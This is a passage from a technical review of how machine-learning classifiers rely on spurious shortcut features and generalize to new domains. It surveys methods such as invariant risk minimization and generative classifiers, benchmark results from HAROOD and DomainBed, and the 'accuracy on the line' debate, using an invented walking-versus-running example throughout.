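The test depends on how the data are balanced. Li and colleagues had no labels for the spurious feature, so they balanced the classes instead. Worst-group accuracy rose from 50.5% to 68.9% on CelebA but was 31.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training. Balancing the classes leaves most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land, so the background still predicted the class in the data used to retrain the last layer. The Waterbirds result therefore does not show that the network had failed to learn the birds' own features.

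Pretraining also makes a successful result harder to interpret. A network pretrained on a million labeled photographs may already have features for recognizing birds before it is trained on Waterbirds. If retraining its last layer succeeds, those features survived training on the biased data, but the result doesn't show whether the network would have learned them from those data alone. For activity recognition, researchers could train a network only on students, then freeze all but its last layer and retrain that layer on younger and older people matched for speed. A good score would mean that the network had learned something besides speed that helps identify activities in both age groups.

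### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to find stable features during training, using differences among several training environments. It looks for features from which one and the same last layer is the best possible in every environment. The practical version adds a penalty to the average loss R in each environment e:

R_e(f) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · f) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

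Here w multiplies the classifier's output. If making the output slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope is not zero, and the classifier is not optimal for that environment.

Young and older people could serve as two environments in the example of walking and running. At 2.1 m/s, the best speed rule strongly favors walking for the young and running for older people, so a rule that suits one group has a large penalty in the other. The flight detector is right 95% of the time in both groups, so its output of ±2.94 is the best possible in each, and its penalty is zero. With a large enough λ, training with IRM would select the detector, even though it is 95% accurate among the young and the combined rule is 99.95% accurate.

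Invariant risk minimization (IRM) works less well in practice. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) lists known difficulties: IRM needs many domains and strong penalties, its theory is weaker for nonlinear models, it is hard to optimize, and it fails easily with very large networks. It needs many domains because the effects of several spurious features can cancel out across two or three, making an unstable combination look stable.

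Large networks can make the penalty ineffective because they can fit every training example. For an example with margin m, the slope is −m / (1 + eᵐ), which is −0.27 at a margin of 1 but only −0.015 at a margin of 6. A network could use speed for most windows, memorize the slow runs, and classify all of them with large margins. Its penalty would then be close to zero in both environments even though it still relied on speed.

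ANDMask, a related method, keeps only the weight updates that point in the same direction in most domains. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, it scored 81.4% on DSADS, one point above ordinary training, but fell one point below ordinary training on USC-HAD and four points below on PAMAP2. These results cannot rule out shortcuts, because a method that fails to find the stable features leaves any shortcut in place.

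### Using more spurious features instead of fewer

Lin and colleagues also found that accuracy can improve without removing any spurious feature. They studied WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a pretrained network and a version of it trained further on the task. On new kinds of images, the averaged network correctly classified many that both original networks misclassified.

They explain this with a picture of a dog with brown fur standing on grass. One network associates grass with cows and gives the classes dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The other associates brown fur with camels and gives scores of 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both networks are wrong, but their average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combined model predicts "dog". It still uses all the spurious features, but each has less influence, and they no longer support the same wrong answer.

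Averaging the scores of two networks that are both wrong can produce the right label only if there are at least three classes. If the only classes are walking and running, both networks must have chosen the same wrong label, and averaging cannot change it. With more activities, combining networks could reduce errors caused by shortcuts without making any of the networks less dependent on them. A higher score in a new domain is therefore not enough to show that a repair has removed a shortcut.

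### Generative classifiers

Most classifiers learn the probability of a label given the input, p(y | x). A generative classifier learns what inputs look like for each label, p(x | y), and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) · p(y)

Once an ordinary classifier can predict the labels from an easy cue, further training does little to teach it anything else. A generative classifier has to model the whole input, including both the bird and the background. For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify an image, the method adds several random samples of noise and has the model estimate that noise under each possible label. It then chooses the label with the smallest average error. For text, they used a language model that starts with the label and predicts the words that follow.

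The table compares the two approaches on five datasets. "Hard cases" means the worst group, a new hospital, or, for the satellite images, the worst region at a later time.

| Dataset | Ordinary, average on familiar data | Generative, average on familiar data | Ordinary, hard cases | Generative, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
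| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative models did better on both familiar data and hard cases. Their scores on hard cases were about what the trend among ordinary models would predict from their scores on familiar data, so they may simply be better classifiers there. On CelebA and CivilComments, they did better on hard cases than ordinary models with the same average accuracy, which is stronger evidence that they use different cues.

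Li and colleagues tested several explanations for the generative classifiers' higher accuracy. In the image experiments, the generative model had 395 million weights and the smallest ordinary network had 26 million, but larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, where both kinds of classifier had the same architecture and size, worst-group accuracy was 35.7% for the ordinary version and 61.4% for the generative one. Training the ordinary version to predict both the text and the label gave 35.4%, so learning to predict the text did not explain the difference.

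In the ordinary classifier, the majority examples soon had almost no influence on the weights, as theories of gradient starvation predict. In the generative classifier, they influenced the weights about as strongly as the minority examples throughout training. This supports the view that ordinary training neglects core features because the majority examples stop influencing the weights before the classifier learns those features. But the generative classifier also lost 11.6 points of average accuracy in the matched comparison, so its gap between groups was smaller partly because it did worse on the majority.

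Li and colleagues used a simple simulation to show when generative classifiers lose their advantage. They compared logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier, with linear discriminant analysis, a generative one that fits a bell curve to each class. The spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the core feature varied little within each class (a standard deviation of 0.15), the generative classifier hardly used the spurious feature. When the core feature varied more (0.6), the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. The generative classifier relies more on features that predict the label consistently, whether or not they are stable across domains.

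Speed is such a feature among the invented young people. Given speed alone, linear discriminant analysis divides the difference between the two averages by the variance, so speed gets the same weight as in the best rule for the young. A generative classifier trained only on students would therefore still classify older people's runs as walks. It can correct a training bias toward the easier cue, but it cannot supply information about older runners that is missing from the students' data.

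## Comparisons across many datasets and pretrained models

Researchers usually test a fix on a few datasets, often ones where they expected or planted a shortcut. Larger comparisons give a better idea of how often shortcuts matter, because they cover many shifts that nobody designed around a particular cue. If unstable cues cause most of the performance drop in new domains, methods that discourage them should beat ordinary training (ERM) fairly consistently.

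In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) used their testbed, DomainBed, to run nine algorithms on seven datasets under the same conditions, and found that carefully implemented ERM did as well as the best of them. They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings, such as the learning rate. Developers normally choose settings by testing on data like those the model will meet in use, but in domain generalization they have no such data.

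### Sixteen methods on wearable sensors

*HAROOD* applies this approach to sensor data. It compares 16 methods, including ERM, on six datasets, using 88,320 trained networks. Four datasets record everyday activities and sports (DSADS, USC-HAD, UCI-HAR and PAMAP2), one records muscle signals during gestures (EMG), and one records signs of stress and emotion (WESAD). The paper tests every method with a convolutional network and with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

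They tested four kinds of shift, each time training on all domains but one:

- **Person:** They divided the people in each of the six datasets into four or five groups.
- **Position:** They treated the five places where DSADS participants wore sensors as separate domains.
- **Dataset:** They used the four activity datasets as domains and kept six activities that all four share.
- **Time:** They cut the recordings in three datasets into four consecutive parts.

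For each kind of shift, the table gives ERM's average accuracy and the margin of the best of the other 15 methods over ERM, in percentage points.

| Shift | ERM, convolutional | Best alternative | ERM, Transformer | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 72.9% | ERM++, +3.0 | 73.0% | Mixup, +2.2 |
| Position | 30.6% | DANN, −0.1 | 41.0% | Mixup, +5.4 |
| Dataset | 35.1% | MMD, +4.7 | 36.4% | CORAL, −0.2 |
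| Time | 81.1% | ERM++, +7.0 | 79.8% | LAG, +4.0 |

No method was best in every comparison. These margins also overstate the advantage of the alternatives, because a developer would have to pick one of the 15 before seeing the results. *HAROOD* recommends CORAL, among other methods, when the setting is unclear. CORAL matches the averages and covariances of features across source domains. With the convolutional network, it scored about 2 points higher than ERM on new people, datasets and times, but 12 points lower on new sensor positions. With the Transformer, it scored 5.5 points lower than ERM on new times and was within a point of it elsewhere.

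The researchers also compared the methods across all 11 combinations of dataset and shift with a statistical test. Only ERM++ was significantly better than ERM with the convolutional network, and no method was significantly better with the Transformer. ERM++ is a form of ordinary training with more careful choices of starting weights, regularization and use of the training data, and it doesn't look for spurious features. It ranked first with the convolutional network but 14th with the Transformer. Nearly half of its average gain of 3.1 points came from one task, recognizing stress and emotion at new times, where it scored 94.7% compared with 79.3% for ERM.

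The choice of settings often mattered more than the choice of method. The main results use the settings that did best on held-out data from the source domains. The researchers also reported "oracle" results, which use the settings that did best on the target domain. Nobody could select settings this way in practice, but the results show what each method could achieve. For new datasets, the oracle raised the convolutional network's accuracy with ERM from 35.1% to 45.1%, just by changing the learning rate and batch size. MMD, the best method under normal selection, reached only 42.0% with oracle settings. Its apparent advantage therefore came from settings that happened to transfer better, not from a higher achievable accuracy.

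Some of the worst failures in the benchmark probably had little to do with shortcuts. MLDG, a method that simulates shifts between domains during training, averaged 35% with the convolutional network and 67% with the Transformer. In one task it assigned nearly every window to the same class, although its internal features separated the classes reasonably well. The researchers therefore suspect that its final classification step failed. Its accuracy on that task also varied widely with its settings.

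Comparing two kinds of shift within one dataset gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a model loses on new people. On PAMAP2, the convolutional network with ERM scored 89% on new parts of the recordings and 75% on new people. On the gesture data, the two scores were almost identical (74.8% and 74.3%). Differences between people seem to matter a great deal in some tasks and very little in others, though even the loss on PAMAP2 does not necessarily come from a shortcut.

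*HAROOD* opens with the example of a model trained on young people that fails on older ones, but the researchers mostly divided participants at random and never grouped them by age. A classifier that relied on speed might therefore lose little accuracy in these experiments, as it might in a leave-one-subject-out test on students. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* recommends choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem. None of the shifts in *HAROOD* is very similar to the one a classifier meant for older adults would face.

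### Which components help

Domain generalization methods often combine several changes to training, which makes it hard to tell what produced a gain. Napoli and Borin, in *On the Components That Enable Robust Generalization in HAR Models* (2026), tested three components separately and together. They used DAGHAR, a collection of six smartphone datasets in a common format, and tested on each dataset after training on the other five.

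The first component, DIFEX, changes the loss to encourage features that stay similar across domains. The second, MixStyle, mixes the mean and spread of one example's features with those of another. The third, pretraining with time-frequency consistency (TF-C), first trains a network without activity labels to match a window's readings over time with that window's frequencies. The table gives average accuracy over four types of network and six target datasets.

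| Training | Random starting weights | After pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.7% | 66.8% |
| ERM with MixStyle | 64.8% | 66.3% |
| DIFEX | 61.6% | 64.1% |
| DIFEX with MixStyle | 61.2% | 64.2% |

Pretraining raised accuracy in every comparison, by about 2 points on average. DIFEX, the component aimed most directly at unstable features, lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Napoli and Borin conclude that future studies should treat pretraining as a standard part of the baseline.

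For plain ERM, the effect of pretraining depended on the network. Pretraining raised the average by 3.4 points for a Transformer, the weakest of the four networks, by 1.9 points for a residual network, and by only 0.2 points for a simpler convolutional network. It lowered the average for the fourth network, TS2Vec, by 1.1 points. TS2Vec with ERM and random starting weights averaged 69.6%, as high as any combination in the study. A developer might gain as much by choosing a better network as by pretraining a poor one.

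The pretraining used only the five source datasets, so any gain must have come from using the same signals differently, not from new people or devices. Pretraining could have reduced reliance on easy cues, since the network had to learn more about each signal than its label requires, but the experiment didn't test for any particular cue. The frequencies in a window also include its step rhythm, so pretraining could just as well have made speed easier to use.

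### Accuracy on the line

Another way to look for shortcuts is to compare many models on the same pair of domains. Across popular benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the source domain usually have higher accuracy in the target domain too. In 2021, Miller and colleagues named this pattern *accuracy on the line*. It holds when, for every model in the comparison,

Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(target accuracy)

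The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches out differences near 100%, where raw accuracies bunch together. The two accuracies rise together if a is positive, and one falls as the other rises if a is negative.

A strong shortcut should produce a negative a, because relying on it more raises accuracy in the source domain and lowers it in the target domain. Many researchers have therefore taken the positive pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. The invented example of walking and running shows when this inference is right and when it is wrong. The first four rows below use the same flight detector and vary the classifier's weight on speed, given as a share of the best weight for young people. The last four rows use the best rule for young people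 and vary the quality of the detector.

| Weight on speed | Detector accuracy | Young people's windows correct | Older people's runs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95.00% | 95% |
| A quarter | 95% | 99.25% | 86% |
| Half | 95% | 99.89% | 59% |
| Full | 95% | 99.95% | 41% |
| Full | 50% (guessing) | 99.87% | 25% |
| Full | 90% | 99.92% | 36% |
| Full | 95% | 99.95% | 41% |
| Full | 99% | 99.98% | 53% |

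When the models differ in how much they rely on speed, the line slopes downward. When they all rely on speed and differ in how well they detect flight, accuracy rises in both groups, even though every model misclassifies about half or more of older people's runs. An upward slope therefore shows that models with higher accuracy in the original domain also have higher accuracy in the new one, but they may still rely on a shortcut. If every model in a comparison learned the same shortcut from the same data, the comparison could easily fail to reveal it.

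In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found reversed lines in several datasets, meaning that models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. A spurious feature alone may not be enough to reverse the line. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), source and target accuracy rose together on colored digits when few labels were wrong, and moved in opposite directions when many were. On satellite images, the line reversed when networks trained on noisy labels until they fitted every example, but not when training stopped earlier.

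*Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) also found that wrong labels make ERM rely more on spurious correlations. In its synthetic experiments, methods designed for new domains resisted this effect and outperformed ERM, but they did not reliably outperform it on real benchmarks. This effect may therefore not be what limits accuracy on those benchmarks.

Strong shortcuts also make it harder to predict a model's accuracy in a new domain from unlabeled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares algorithms for this and reports that they fail on datasets where an attribute is strongly correlated with the class. As a check, it also tests five algorithms on individual classes, which lack this correlation, from PACS, an image collection that includes photographs and sketches. The predicted and true orders of accuracy then agreed fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

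### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts?

ERM may look hard to beat because using a shortcut never lowers its score on the benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still show the line, so they concluded that these are the wrong tests for robustness to spurious correlations. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of shifts from real applications such as tissue slides from different hospitals.

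Earlier work supports part of this argument. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that the satellite images in WILDS test a model on pictures taken several years after the training images, but do not reverse a spurious correlation from the training data. *OoD Bench* (2022) measures two kinds of shift separately. In diversity shift, the target domain contains features absent from training, such as a new drawing style. In correlation shift, familiar features relate to the label differently than they did in training. Methods that do well on one kind have limitations on the other. Only correlation shift matches the definition of a shortcut, so a method's average score over both kinds is a poor measure of how well it handles either.

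The argument establishes which datasets should be used to test a repair, but not how often natural shifts are harmful. A researcher who keeps only datasets without accuracy on the line will find harmful shifts in all of them because of how they were selected. If most natural shifts don't involve a harmful change in correlation, developers have good reason to use ERM in most cases, though the benchmarks can't show what will happen in the rest.

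In a later paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden failures within the standard benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target examples each one classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of these examples, of a chosen size, on which the models that do best in the source domain do worst.

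| Dataset | Target examples | Largest subset with a clearly reversed line |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 |
| Photographs from different collections (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 |
| Camera-trap animals | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 |

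Here, "clearly reversed" means a correlation of −0.3 or lower between source and target accuracy. For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole target set but −0.60 over a subset containing 77% of it. For the camera-trap images, where Beery and colleagues had studied failures at new sites, the correlation was 0.89 over the whole target set but −0.77 over a subset of up to 1,000 images.

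Because OODSelect searches for a reversal, it could find one by chance. To guard against this, the researchers chose the subset with one set of models and measured the correlation with others. The reversal remained when the two sets contained different types of network, though its strength changed. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The correlation was near zero in the subsets of images that models most often got wrong, so the reversed subsets weren't simply the hardest examples.

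These checks make a convincing case that the subsets reflect real patterns, but they don't prove that spurious features caused them. For example, hospitals may consistently label borderline X-rays differently. A model that learns the source hospitals' labeling habits more precisely would then score higher there and disagree more often with the new hospital's labels. Uniformly random labeling errors wouldn't have this effect. The researchers found that some conditions and patient groups were more common in the X-ray subset than in the full set, which could help narrow down the cause, but they did not edit any images to test a specific cue. For datasets without this kind of information, they tried to describe the subsets with language models, but the results were inconsistent.

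### Causal features against all features

Studies of tabular data, in which each example is a row of named variables, can test more directly whether models that use only causes of the outcome generalize better. An analyst can often judge which variables are causes, train one model on those alone and another on all the variables, and compare the two in a new domain. Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt did this for 16 tasks, in areas such as health, employment and education, in their 2024 paper *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* Models that used every variable were more accurate than the causal models in both the source and target domains, and their accuracy fell no more between domains than that of the causal models.

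This result is compatible with failures caused by shortcuts, because an unstable feature can help under a mild shift and still cause many errors under a larger one. In the invented example, the combined rule gets only 41% of older people's runs right when they average 2.1 m/s, compared with 95% for the flight detector alone. If older people instead averaged 2.7 m/s, roughly the 15% decline that researchers measured among regular runners, the combined rule would get 96% right, slightly more than the detector. On walks and runs together, the combined rule stays ahead until older people's average running speed falls below about 2.56 m/s, or 20% below the young average, because it hardly ever gets walks wrong.

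Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why ERM often beats models restricted to stable features. The available source domains usually don't contain enough information to identify those features, and even when they do, the features may predict the outcome poorly in the target domain.

One objection to Nastl and Hardt's comparison is that it depends on their lists of causes. A causal model may do badly because the dataset doesn't record the most important causes, or because the analyst left some out. Using an algorithm to choose the causes isn't an easy alternative. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) used the same lists for six real datasets to test a method designed to find causal features. The method found more of the listed causes than random selection would in four of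 the six datasets, compared with two for the ordinary version.

A feature can also be stable without being a cause. In an example from Kostin and colleagues, one symptom of skin cancer may differ between populations with different skin tones, while another looks the same in both. A doctor in either population could use the second symptom, but a list of causes would omit it because it is an effect of the disease. Leaving out all effects may therefore discard some of the best core features along with the spurious ones.

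This matters especially for activity recognition, where the sensor signal is an effect of the activity. Running, for example, produces the acceleration at the wrist. A model restricted to causes in Nastl and Hardt's sense couldn't use any of the signal. In activity recognition papers, "causal" means something closer to "stable" when it describes a flight phase or a rhythm, so the tabular results neither support nor refute those papers' claims.

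Kostin and colleagues also studied what changes when a developer has a few labeled examples from the target domain. Suppose the developer has already trained K candidate models on different sets of features that might be stable. Let Δ be the difference in target error between the best candidate and the next best, and n the number of labeled target examples. For linear regression, they proved that the developer can reliably benefit from the best candidate if Δ is larger than roughly

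log(K) / n

and that no method can do so reliably if Δ is much smaller. Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes twice as many labels. Ordinary cross-validation may need four times as many. They also showed that large changes in how the data arise produce large differences between the candidates, so knowledge of causes helps most under large shifts. For a watch, a few labeled walks and runs might be enough to show that the speed rule is badly wrong for its wearer, but not to choose between two rules that perform almost equally well.

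### Image-text models and the breadth of their data

Large pretrained models could avoid many of these problems by training on examples from almost every domain. Image-text models such as CLIP learn from huge collections of captioned web images, and they often do well on unusual kinds of images. It is hard to tell whether this comes from a better way of learning or from having seen similar images before.

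*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this by sorting images from LAION, a very large web collection, into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings, then training CLIP models on each kind alone and on mixtures. Models trained on just one kind performed only about as well on the other as networks trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection. CLIP's usual robustness therefore seems to depend largely on having both kinds in its training data, since more images of one kind don't make up for a lack of the other.

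*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that when a benchmark starts from a pretrained network, the network's weights can carry information about the test domain. Researchers can't easily avoid pretraining because common datasets such as PACS and VLCS are too small to train a network from scratch. The paper suggests starting from networks pretrained without labels, which leak less of this information.

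Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested image-text models on their difficult subsets, without further training. On the camera-trap animals, the models that did better at the familiar sites also did better on the difficult subset, with a correlation of 0.84. The correlations for the other image datasets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Among ordinary classifiers, those that did better on familiar data had tended to do worse on these subsets.

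Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues caution against treating this as evidence of robustness. The image-text models were not trained on the benchmark's source sites in particular, so those sites were no more familiar to them than the new one. The models may even have seen images from all the sites, since the dataset is public. Either way, the test does not involve moving from a known domain to an unknown one. A positive correlation also doesn't show how many animals the models misclassified.

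### Multimodal language models

Models that answer questions about images can also rely on misleading cues, for instance by naming an object that usually appears in a scene but is missing from the image. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests whether training on some spurious correlations helps a model with others it hasn't seen. The paper fine-tunes Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, varying the share of examples with a misleading cue from 0% to 100%. It keeps whole types of correlation out of training, so the models can't pass the test by memorizing particular cues.

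As the share rose, both models became more accurate on the unseen types of misleading example but less accurate on ordinary ones. The paper suggests that the models may have learned another shortcut. If the obvious answer is wrong in nearly every training example, a model can do well by avoiding it, but this rule fails when the obvious answer is right. A test made up only of misleading images would show the gain in accuracy but not the loss on ordinary images.

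Both models are small and well behind current ones, so the experiment leaves open how much today's largest systems rely on such cues. It does show that a test of accuracy on misleading examples should be paired with a matching test on ordinary ones.

### Pretrained models on sensor data

Most language models are trained on little raw accelerometer data. *HAROOD* includes a small test of HARGPT, a method that puts the readings into a written prompt and asks a language model to name the activity. With GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's 2025 open model, HARGPT scored about 5.5% on each of two groups of people from USC-HAD. A small network trained with ERM on the other groups scored 67% and 65%.

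Guessing among the 12 activities would give about 8%, so the language model apparently got nothing useful from the readings. This failure can't be a shortcut in the usual sense, because the model had no source domain in which a shortcut rule worked. The comparison was also uneven, because the small network had trained on labeled recordings from the same dataset. A better test would also train the language model on sensor data. *HAROOD* describes a system trained this way, SensorLLM, which first learns to connect signals with text and reportedly generalizes well between datasets.

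Results like these need to be checked for leaked test data. A 2024 paper by Haresamudram and colleagues reported that large language models had memorized sensor datasets. If a model was trained on a public dataset before being tested on it, its accuracy on that dataset may not carry over to data from a new person's watch.

Larger networks trained only on sensor data gave mixed results. On the gesture dataset, *HAROOD* reports that ERM's accuracy rose from 66% with a small network to 70% with a medium one and 72% with a large one. With Fish, a method that encourages gradients from different domains to point in the same direction, accuracy fell from 78% with the small network to 76% with the large one. The small network trained with Fish therefore did better than the large one trained with ERM. These tests cover one dataset and networks far smaller than a language model, so they are weak evidence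 about the effect of much greater scale.

Neither the benchmark nor Napoli and Borin's study compares models with and without pretraining on younger and older wearers. To test whether pretraining reduces reliance on speed, researchers could pretrain one network on unlabeled recordings from students and another on the same number of recordings from people of all ages, then train both to recognize activities using the same labeled data from students. If only the second network did better on older people's slow runs, the gain would come from the wider age range in its pretraining data. If both improved equally over a network without pretraining, pretraining would be the likelier cause.
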